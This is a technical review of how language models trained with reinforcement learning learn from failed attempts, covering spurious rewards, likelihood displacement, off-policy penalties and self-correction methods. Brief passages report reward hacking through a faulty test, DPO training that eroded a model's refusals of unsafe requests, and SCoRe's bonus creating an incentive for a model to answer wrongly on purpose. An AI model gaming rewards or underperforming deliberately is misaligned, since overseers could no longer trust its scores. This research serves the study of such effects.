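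A high pass@256 is useful only to someone who can pick out the correct attempt. This is easy for programs with good tests, and during training, when the verifier does it. Someone who reads only one answer depends on pass@1, where all five methods scored within 2.5 points of one another on MATH.

### Gains from rewards without information

A more awkward problem is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under almost any reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained it with GRPO for 300 steps and replaced the usual answer check with progressively worse ones. Before training, it solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The gains were as follows:

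| An attempt earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers in the third row were plausible mistakes, because the model itself had tended to give them. Rewards assigned by coin toss did not depend on anything in the attempt, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did.

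Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models improved little or got worse under such rewards. Correct rewards also clearly outperformed the others on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to this model's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, it did this in 65 percent of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. Training raised the share to over 90 percent, even when the rewards were meaningless. But the increase in code use cannot explain the whole gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, going from 65 to 90 percent would have raised the overall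 score from 49.4 to 57.6 percent, which is about 8 of the 21 points gained.

In a later version of the work, Shao and colleagues point to clipping as the reason random rewards can favour a habit. Clipping limits how far one batch can move a token's probability, for example to 20 percent of its current value. A token at 90 percent can then fall only to 72 percent, but the limit never stops its rise, because an 11 percent increase already takes it to 100 percent. A token at 10 percent can rise only to 12 percent or fall only to 8 percent. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so the uneven limit leaves a drift toward tokens that were already likely.

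Other researchers suspect that the model had been trained on the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty verifiers, gives the main evidence. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its own training problems do not appear among the model's listed data sources, but the model could still have memorised the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

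Some of the gain may not come from learning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat format substantially lowers the scores of untrained Qwen models, so a model can appear to improve just by getting used to the format. Zhu and colleagues' untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 63.2 percent on MATH, almost 14 points above Shao and colleagues' starting figure for the same model. The comparison is rough because the test sets and sampling settings differ, but it suggests that more than half of the gain from coin tosses could come from how the researchers asked the questions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

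This casts most doubt on comparisons with the untrained model. The 12.5 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from training on failures alone may include some improvement that any training would have produced. Neither team ran a useful control, which would be to penalise the same number of attempts, chosen at random. Comparisons between two trained copies are more reliable, because both copies started from the same model and answered the same prompts. A poor starting format doesn't explain why the success-only copy scored 5.7 points lower than the failure-only copy at 256 attempts.

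Qwen models also don't improve under every kind of training. Two of Tang and colleagues' three models, both descended from Qwen, got worse or made no steady progress when trained on failures alone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that random rewards can have useful effects outside the Qwen family too, depending on the starting model and the prompt. In one test, researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome changed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

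### How far the results extend

Zhu and Tang and their colleagues compared successes with failures only on models that belong to the Qwen family or build on it, and the largest has eight billion parameters. Song and colleagues' work on a Llama model supports the finding that reinforcement learning reduces variety, but they did not train on successes and failures separately. Zhu and colleagues list other model families as a question for future work.

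*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) nevertheless cites the failure-only result in support of a general claim that telling a model what to avoid is inherently more efficient than telling it what to prefer. The argument is that errors are discrete and can be listed, while good responses are continuous and depend on context, so ruling out errors leaves probability concentrated on good responses. Mathematics is a poor example of this because a problem usually has one right answer and any number of wrong ones. The garbled text from Qwen3-8B-Base also shows that probability taken from errors can end up on something worse.

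Both comparisons used only maths problems for training. A3PO's gains on science questions and programming suggest that a better balance between successes and failures can help outside mathematics, though the models in those tests had also trained only on maths. Tang and colleagues did not test search or coding agents, citing a limited computing budget. An agent may take dozens of actions before it learns whether it succeeded, so penalising a whole failed attempt would penalise many more sound steps along with the mistake. Failure-only training could therefore affect agents quite differently from models solving maths problems.

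## How penalties misfire, and which failures are useful

When a penalty makes a failed attempt less likely, the probability it loses goes to other outputs. Tang and colleagues found that penalising likely tokens increased the variety of a policy's outputs, while penalising unlikely tokens reduced it. A calculation with three outputs shows why.

### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose a model gives output A with probability 0.90, B with 0.09 and C with 0.01. A penalty of one unit step lowers the penalised output's logit by one minus its probability and raises each other output's logit by that other output's probability. Penalising C therefore changes the logits of A, B and C by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its logit change, then rescaled so that the three add up to one.

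| Output penalised | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.980 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| A | 0.882 | 0.107 | 0.011 |

Penalising C cuts B's probability by about half, although nobody has judged B. B's logit rises, but A's rises ten times as much, and A gains all the probability that B and C lose. Two more penalties on C would reduce B's probability to about 0.7 percent. Penalising A instead makes both B and C a little more likely.

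For small steps, output $i$ gains from a penalty on output $j$ only if

$$p_i + p_j > \sum_k p_k^2.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that two draws from the policy give the same output, about 0.82 here. Penalizing C lowers B's probability because B and C together have only 0.10, which is below 0.82, while penalizing A raises it because A and B together have 0.99. So when one output dominates a policy, penalties spread probability only if they apply to that output.

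A model that learns from fresh attempts rarely makes this update, because it draws C only once in a hundred tries, but a fixed training set can contain C any number of times. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a "squeezing effect" of this kind and use it to explain why direct preference optimization (DPO) on outputs from another policy eventually makes even the preferred outputs less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that handle images as well as text, traces the effect to "easy negatives", for which the training loss is already small. DPO weakens its updates on pairs that contain them, but often not by enough. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that penalties can make a model repeat itself more.

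### Right answers that resemble wrong ones

In the calculation, each output has its own logit, but a language model computes all its logits from shared weights, so a penalty on one answer also affects answers it represents similarly. In preference training, this can make the preferred answer itself less likely, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. DPO allows this because it only compares the two answers in a pair. If the preferred answer's probability falls from 60 to 40 percent and the rejected answer's from 30 to 5, their ratio rises from 2 to 8, while the total probability of all other answers rises from 10 to 55 percent.

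Razin and colleagues showed the effect with one prompt and one-word answers. The model read a statement and said whether it agreed, and DPO then trained it to prefer one word over another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this drop was harmless because the probability went mainly to other spellings of "yes".

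A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a penalty on "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose the model places "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 1.5 on a single scale, and each word's logit is its position multiplied by the model's internal state, plus a constant for that word. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", the update changes the state by the difference between their positions, $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. This lowers the logit of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 0.75, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but if the model started at 85 percent "No", 10 percent "Yes" and 5 percent "Never", it is now at about 73, 23 and 3 percent.

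The same thing can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. To find the pairs responsible, they measured how similar the two answers look to the model:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_+, H_- \rangle - \lVert H_+ \rVert^2,$$

where $H_+$ and $H_-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and the rejected answer. A higher score means a more similar pair. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and did so better than adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

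GRPO has a related problem, even though it samples its own attempts. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, had three small models each make eight attempts at every maths question. They applied a single GRPO update, measured how the probability of the correct attempts had changed, and reset the model before the next question. Some correct attempts became less likely, and many barely gained. Without the penalties, correct attempts generally gained much more, several times more on many questions. On some questions they gained less, which shows that the penalties had been helping there.

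### The cost of penalising a whole attempt

On the questions with the smallest gains, failed attempts tended to be almost right or to give the right answer in the wrong format. In one example from Deng and colleagues, the model had to count the numbers below 30 that are both odd and prime. A failed attempt listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises every token in that attempt, including the correct list of primes, which also appears in the successful attempts.

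Deng and colleagues estimate how much the penalty on each token would hurt the correct attempts in the same group, then weaken the most harmful penalties. Across five training runs, this raised the average score on five maths tests by between 0.8 and 2.4 points compared with GRPO. These gains depend on few problems, because the average gives the 2024 AIME, with 30 problems, the same weight as much larger tests, and the researchers scored one answer per problem. In the run with the smallest gain, one extra AIME problem accounts for almost all of the 0.8 points. Removing every penalty lowered the average by 1.3 points, and one AIME problem accounts for half of that drop.

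Steps that occur in both right and wrong attempts get pushed in both directions. With two successes in eight attempts, GRPO puts a total weight of 3.46 on each side, so the net push on a step is roughly

$$3.46 \times (\text{share of successes with the step} - \text{share of failures with it}).$$

A step that appears in every attempt gets no net push. But Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) observed in *Unearthing Gems from Stones* that models check and correct their work more often in failed attempts, partly because those attempts are longer. If a check appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures, its net push is about −1.15. The check may still have been a good idea, since a model has more reason to check its work after something has gone wrong. With unlimited fresh attempts, the average update would in effect compare checking with not checking from the same point in a solution,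 but eight attempts rarely include both choices from the same point.

Yang and colleagues split failed attempts into steps and had two other models grade each one. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong, while a step that repairs the error or starts a new approach counts as right. If both graders approve a step, the method reduces its penalty or rewards it. On several maths and coding tests, this outperformed methods that penalise whole attempts, but one grader was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which costs far more to run than an answer check. Setlur and colleagues' per-step preference training narrows the penalty to individual steps without an outside grader.

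*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) combines both causes of displacement in one theorem for agents that search for information. Penalizing wrong attempts harms correct ones most when the wrong attempts are already unlikely, like output C, or closely resemble the correct ones.

### Why old failures are more dangerous than old successes

Sampling new attempts takes a lot of compute, so many systems reuse attempts from an older policy. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why reusing failures is riskier than reusing successes. The simplest objective adds the log-probability of each stored success and subtracts that of each stored failure. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the objective can gain only a limited amount from making a success more likely. But a log-probability can fall indefinitely, so there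 is no limit to the gain from making a failure less likely. Cutting a failure's probability from 10 percent to 1 percent improves the objective by about 2.3, and so does every further tenfold cut. Training can therefore always improve the objective by making stored failures even less likely, regardless of the effect on the rest of the model.

Their method tapers the penalty as the failure becomes less likely. If $\mu(y)$ is the probability of attempt $y$ under the policy that produced it and $\pi(y)$ is its probability now, the weight of a failure is

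$$\min\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\ 1\right).$$

A failure that has become a tenth as likely gets a tenth of the penalty. Successes keep their full weight, because scaling them the same way would almost eliminate reinforcement for successes that have become unlikely, which need it most. The penalty can shrink quickly because it is scaled by the change in probability of the whole attempt. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1 percent less likely, the attempt's probability falls to 0.7 percent of what it was.

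Le Roux and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with a fixed set of 16 attempts at each GSM8K problem. Without the taper, the model's accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions had no recognisable answer. Proximal policy optimization soon stopped improving, because its clipping excludes attempts whose probability has moved too far. Training on successes alone was stable but scored well below the tapered method.

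The tapered method worked best when successes made up 10 to 20 percent of the total weight. That is close to their share in Zhu and colleagues' Weighted-REINFORCE runs on MATH, which would have been roughly 15 to 25 percent. The comparison is loose because the taper keeps shrinking the penalties during training.

A simpler way to limit penalties is to lower the baseline. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that Asymmetric REINFORCE sets the baseline somewhat below the group's average reward. With two successes in eight attempts, the average is 0.25. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 raises the advantage of each success from +0.75 to +0.85 and of each failure from −0.25 to −0.15. Every attempt gets the same extra 0.1, so the change amounts to imitating the older policy that produced the attempts. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the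 same interpretation and defends it on the grounds that failures from an older policy are not especially worth learning from.

Le Roux and colleagues object that a baseline low enough to guarantee stability removes the failures from training. In practice, lowering the baseline by a smaller amount can still help. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that, in one off-policy setting, asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 percent over seven maths tests and GRPO averaged 46.4 percent. But GRPO did better on AMC23 and both AIME sets, which contain some of the harder problems.

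Rewards and penalties can also become unbalanced when sampling and training run at the same time. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, but *ASymPO* (2026) points out that the loss multiplies each advantage by the attempt's negative log-probability. If that negative log-probability averages twice as much per token for failures as for successes, the penalties dominate the loss. Comparing each attempt with the policy that produced it normally keeps rewards and penalties on a similar scale, but some asynchronous systems skip this comparison.

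Heavy penalties can also fail in ordinary online training. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on 25,000 programming problems. Runs that gave extra weight to failures learned quickly at first, but their reward later declined and pass@100 dropped. The researchers explain that correct programs resemble one another, while wrong ones differ in many ways. Most of the unrelated penalties cancel when added together, leaving a single direction that suppresses tokens that aren't code. In the smaller model, up to 90 percent of the change in the weights was in the output layer.

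These runs lost variety in their answers even though their entropy stayed high. Decugis and colleagues found no correlation between entropy and pass@100. They recommend giving failures extra weight only late in training, although their failure-heavy runs made their fastest progress early.

### Imitating wrong attempts

A model might learn something by imitating failed attempts if they contain many sound steps. Yang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two copies of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on solutions from a public dataset of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They trained one copy on 19,000 solutions with right answers and the other on 19,000 with wrong answers to the same problems.

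| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10.00 | 13.33 |
| Trained on right answers | 52.75 | 39.42 |
| Trained on wrong answers | 41.67 | 34.00 |

On these figures, the wrong solutions produced about three quarters as much improvement as the right ones. But the first row is a doubtful baseline, because Yang and colleagues say they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Base but compare the results with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has had further training. The reported gain of 31.67 points therefore mixes the effect of the wrong solutions with the difference between the two models. This problem does not affect the gap between the two trained copies, which is 11 points on the 2024 problems and 5 on the 2025 problems.

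The wrong solutions also came from a much stronger model. They could teach a model that normally writes short answers to reason at length, try alternatives and check its work, even though their final answers were wrong. A model imitating its own failures would have much less to gain. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues started from a model that already reasoned at length and fine-tuned it only on its own correct answers. Its score on AIME 2024 dropped by 7.5 points, while the methods that also penalised failures all did better.

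### Near misses

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared wrong answers by how plausible they were. They trained one version of Mistral-7B on right answers to multiple-choice science questions and another on wrong answers. To answer a new question, they rated each option by its log-probability under the right-answer version minus its log-probability under the wrong-answer version. The right-answer version alone scored 66 percent, up from 60 before training, and combining the two versions this way raised the score to 81. Going from 64 to 128 wrong examples added nearly 15 points.

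The most useful wrong answers were other options from the same question. For "Which substance is a compound?", the right answer was table salt and a near miss was salt water. Wrong answers to other science questions helped less. Even unrelated phrases such as "is playing the piano" brought the combination to 70 percent. Hamdan and Yuret argue that the wrong answers must help the model use knowledge it already has, because a few hundred of them cannot supply missing facts. Some of the gain might also come from learning how test writers word their wrong options.

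Hamdan and Yuret didn't penalise anything in this experiment. They trained a second version of the model to make wrong answers more likely, and used it only for comparison. Together, the two versions can rank given options but can't easily write an answer of their own.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested the use of plausible failures in preference training. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write coherent solutions with wrong answers, then used these solutions as the rejected half of DPO pairs. The preferred half came from correct attempts by the model they wanted to improve, which had already been trained with GRPO. The averages below are recalculated from the seven test scores, because Di and colleagues divided their sum by eight.

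| Starting model | GRPO only | Then DPO with ordinary failures | Then DPO with plausible failures | Then imitation of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 | 26.8 |

Training with plausible failures worked better than training with ordinary ones on all three models. But it beat GRPO alone by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the individual scores don't support the 2.03 percent improvement that Di and colleagues claim. Imitating wrong solutions made all three models worse, which didn't happen in Yang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because these three models had already been through reinforcement learning.

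The ordinary failures mainly involved faulty logic, while the plausible ones more often applied a wrong fact or theorem within an otherwise coherent argument. It also mattered that the rejected solutions were wrong. When Di and colleagues stopped requiring a wrong answer, DPO lowered the untreated 7B model's average on five maths tests from 33.3 to 27.0. Wrong solutions can also escape the penalty, since it applies only to failures that a verifier detects.

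Near misses look like the best failures to learn from in these experiments but the most harmful ones in the work on displacement. Both can be true because a near miss differs from a right answer in only a few places. Those places are informative, but a penalty on the whole attempt also applies to everything the two answers share. Hamdan and Yuret avoided this by keeping what was learned from wrong answers in a separate version of the model, and Deng and colleagues reduced it by sparing the shared tokens. Di and colleagues penalised whole attempts, which may be one reason their gains were so small.

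### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, but some other rules do give these failures an advantage, as a comparison of weighting rules by Decugis and colleagues makes clear. For eight failed attempts, the advantages would be as follows:

| Rule | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|
| GRPO, with or without division by the standard deviation | 0 |
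| Fixed baseline of 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Group average as baseline, but never below 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | −1 |
| Asymmetric REINFORCE, baseline lowered by 0.1 | +0.1 |

The last rule slightly reinforces all eight failures, which follows from its tendency to imitate the older policy. (Decugis and colleagues write the shift in the baseline with the opposite sign and therefore class the method as one that favours penalties.)

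Whether a penalty helps in such a group depends on which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose that in the earlier example A and B are wrong and C, which has a probability of 1 percent, is right. Penalising A raises C to about 1.1 percent, but penalising B lowers it to about 0.45 percent. The model gives A ten times as often as B, so C gains slightly on average. Penalties are therefore most promising when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. If its wrong answers are varied and individually unlikely, penalties may only make its most common mistake more likely.

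Another option is to keep sampling until an attempt succeeds. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for spending more attempts on problems with a success rate close to zero, but leaves the idea untested for lack of computing power. At a success rate of 1 percent, eight attempts have an 8 percent chance of including a success, 64 have a 47 percent chance, and it takes about 300 to reach 95 percent. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, more attempts will not help, and it needs information from another source.

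## Turning failures into corrections

A correction specifies what should replace a failed attempt, while a penalty only makes that attempt less likely. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) give an example with a single arithmetic error in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. A number $n$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the model had to find the remainder when $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$ is divided by 7. It correctly reduced the problem to $4 \times 6 \times 8 = 192$, then wrote that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. The correct remainder is 3, since $7 \times 27 = 189$.

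Penalizing this attempt lowers the probability of writing "1" and of everything written before it. If the model's second choice was "5", most of the lost probability may go to "5". A correction can direct it to "3", but only if the system can determine that 3 is right.

### Corrections in the learner's own situations

Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert, collected corrections of this kind before language models were widely used. Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. The recordings contain few examples of recovering from the edge of the road, because a good driver rarely ends up there. A steering mistake therefore puts the program in an unfamiliar situation, where it is likely to make another error.

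Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how quickly such errors can add up. A learner with an error rate of $\epsilon$ in situations the expert encounters can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. They also give an exact formula for a case of sequence prediction in which each prediction depends on the last. With an error rate of 1 percent, it gives an average of about 9.4 mistakes in 50 steps, compared with 0.5 if errors did not compound.

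Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy to copy it.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the results to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

Ross and colleagues prove that the extra loss from the learner's mistakes then grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, as long as the expert could recover from any one mistake within a few steps. They tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. The main difficulty is that the expert must be available for any situation the learner reaches, including ones the expert would never get into. This was easy to arrange in the Mario game because the expert was a planning program that played almost perfectly.

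Language models have the same problem because each new token depends on the text so far. If a model trained only on correct solutions writes that 192 leaves a remainder of 1, it has to continue from a kind of text that its training data did not contain.

### Three training targets from one mistake

A system can turn the wrong remainder into training data in several ways. The simplest is to train on the repaired solution alone. The input is the problem, the target is a solution ending in 3, and the failed attempt is left out. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, receives feedback and tries again. Training then makes good second attempts more likely when the model sees only the original problem. The repaired solution looks like any other success, but it can come from a problem the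 model would rarely solve unaided. Training on it doesn't teach the model what to do after writing a wrong remainder.

A second target keeps the mistake in the input and trains the model on what should come next, such as "Check: $7 \times 27 = 189$, so the remainder is 3." *Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \log P(\tilde y_j \mid x,\, y_{<t},\, \tilde y_{<j}),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to and including the mistake, and $\tilde y$ is the repair. The sum runs only over tokens in the repair. If it also covered the attempt, the model would learn to write the wrong remainder before correcting it. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) builds repairs into a single solution, which can contain ordinary steps, steps that report an error, and corrected steps.

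The third target needs no new solution. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use two copies of the model. The student makes an attempt with only the problem in its input. The teacher, a copy with feedback on the attempt added to its input, then computes how likely each token should have been. The advantage of a possible next token is

$$A(\text{token}) = \log \frac{\pi(\text{token} \mid \text{problem, feedback, text so far})}{\pi(\text{token} \mid \text{problem, text so far})}.$$

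Wherever the two copies agree in the attempt, the advantage is zero and training changes nothing. The correct steps leading to 192 would therefore get little or no penalty, unlike under GRPO.

The table compares this guidance with a plain penalty at the point where the model writes the remainder. The probabilities are invented. The last two columns show how one unit step changes each token's logit.

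| Next token | Student | Teacher | Change from a penalty on "1" | Change from guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 60% | 5% | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| "5" | 30% | 5% | +0.30 | +0.01 |
| "3" | 10% | 90% | +0.10 | +0.40 |

Both updates lower the logit of "1" by about the same amount. The penalty raises "5" three times as much as "3", because the student already gave "5" a higher probability, while the guidance gives almost the whole increase to "3", the right answer. But this works only if the teacher can use the feedback. If the feedback were only that the answer is wrong, the teacher might also move most of its probability to "5".

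*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. The teacher's input includes what happened after the agent's action, and the agent can learn from the action even if it failed. The feedback makes the teacher's input longer than the student's, so the method has to match tokens by their position within the action.

### Sources of corrections and their risks

When a model fails a problem, STaR gives it the known answer as a hint and keeps the resulting rationale if it ends in that answer. This step needs no information beyond the answer key.

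The model might justify the answer after the fact instead of deriving it. Given the hint that the remainder is 3, it might work out that $7 \times 27 = 189$, assert without calculation that 192 leaves a remainder of 3, or miscalculate the product 192 as 185, which also leaves 3. An answer check accepts all three rationales, but only the first teaches the model how to avoid the mistake.

A stronger model can write a complete repair and may also explain the error, but its solutions can be harder to learn from. Setlur and colleagues found that small models learned more from their own correct solutions than from those of GPT-4 and Gemini. Hübotter and colleagues point out that a stronger model may not exist if the aim is to go beyond the best current models.

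Tests and tools are an easy source of feedback. In one example from Hübotter and colleagues, the environment reports a division by zero, the line where it happened, and the input that caused it. This shows where the program stopped, but the mistake may be elsewhere, and the report doesn't show how to fix it. Feedback can also mislead if a test is wrong, as in the reward-hacking experiment with GPT-4o-mini.

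A remark from a user can be even harder to interpret. In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. The model writes a program that includes $n$, and the user replies, "Don't include n." With this remark in its input, the teacher correctly disagrees with the part of the program that sets the end of the range. But the first program was a reasonable reading of the request. Training removes the remark from the input, so the model would learn to leave out $n$ for the next person who makes the same request. A system that learns from such remarks has to distinguish an error from one user's preference.

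### RISE and the value of a second attempt

Two methods from 2024 train a model to improve its own answer when asked to try again. *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, RISE. Much like DAgger, RISE begins with attempts from the model it is training. For each attempt, it gets a better response from a stronger model or picks the best of 16 new responses from the same model. It then trains the model to produce the better response given the problem and the earlier attempts, with more weight on responses that earned more reward.

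Qu and colleagues compared five successive attempts with five independent ones on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, taking a majority vote over the answers in each case. The Llama 2 results use corrections from a stronger model, and the Llama 3 results use Llama 3's own corrections. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | One attempt | Vote over five separate attempts | Vote over five successive attempts |
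|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.5 | 22.8 | 11.1 |
| After a preliminary stage of fine-tuning | 32.9 | 45.4 | 39.2 |
| After one round of RISE | 35.6 | 49.7 | 50.7 |
| After two rounds | 37.3 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.3 | 69.7 | 52.5 |
| After one round of RISE | 65.6 | 80.7 | 73.8 |

After two rounds, Llama 2 scored four points higher when it revised its answers than when it started afresh each time, so it had learned to make some use of its earlier attempts. Llama 3 still did better by starting afresh. Qu and colleagues expected this, since they had the computing resources for only one round with self-generated corrections. They also report that Mistral-7B gained 6.6 points over successive attempts after training on its own corrections, but the scores they list, 36.8 and 39.5, differ by only 2.7.

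Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on the stronger model's correct answers alone, without the preceding failed attempts. This model solved 34.0 percent of problems after five successive attempts, compared with 55.0 percent for RISE. The comparison is not exact, because RISE also weighted its data by reward. The failed attempts helped again in a closer comparison, which placed the answers either directly after the problem or after the failed attempts. The first target in the list above therefore seems to be a poor way to teach revision, although these results are only weak evidence about its value for first attempts.

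### Two ways that imitation fails

Kumar and colleagues studied why models learn so little from imitating corrections. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve MATH problems and then to review its answers, without telling it whether they were right. Before any training, the review lowered accuracy. The model changed its answer from wrong to right on 4.6 percent of all problems and from right to wrong on 15.8 percent.

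The researchers then fine-tuned the model on records of corrections. They trained one version on the model's own successful revisions and another on wrong solutions artificially paired with right ones. They also tried adding examples in which both solutions were right. The last row shows their own method, SCoRe.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
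| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Artificial pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the weak results of imitation partly to the recorded mistakes, which come from the original model and differ from those the trained model makes. During training on the artificial pairs, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. DAgger addresses this problem by collecting new data after each round.

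The other reason is that the model settles on one narrow way of correcting, which often means changing almost nothing. At the extreme, the model trained on pairs with right-to-right examples never changed an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Fresh attempts do not prevent this: when the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, both attempts improved but the difference between them did not grow. A model can earn full reward on the training problems by getting the first answer right and repeating it, so it gets no extra reward for learning to revise.

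SCoRe has two stages to prevent this. In the first, the model earns reward only for its second attempt, and a strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. In the second stage, both attempts earn reward, and the second also gets a bonus of

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two attempts. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, changing a wrong answer to a right one earns a bonus of 2, while spoiling a right answer costs 2.

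For any $\alpha$ above 1, this bonus means a model could earn more by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. Over both attempts, two right answers earn $1 + 1 = 2$, but a wrong answer followed by a right one earns $0 + 1 + 2 = 3$. The results show little sign of this. On MATH, first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0 percent, against 61.8 percent for a model trained only on single attempts. On HumanEval, a programming test, it fell from 53.7 to 52.4 percent, a difference of two problems.

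On MATH, SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. The change in accuracy between attempts improved by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4. Of those, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers, and only 1.2 from an increase in the share of all problems that the model repaired. The 1.2 points slightly understate the improvement in repair, because the trained model had fewer wrong answers to fix. It repaired 14.5 percent of them, compared with just under 10 percent before training.

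The gain over ordinary training is also smaller than one might expect from the headline number. SCoRe reached 64.4 percent with two attempts per problem, 2.6 points more than single-attempt training reached with one. But it used additional attempts more efficiently. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting over 32 separate attempts added 7.4 points, while making 16 attempts and revising each once added 10.5.

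### Trial and error within one answer

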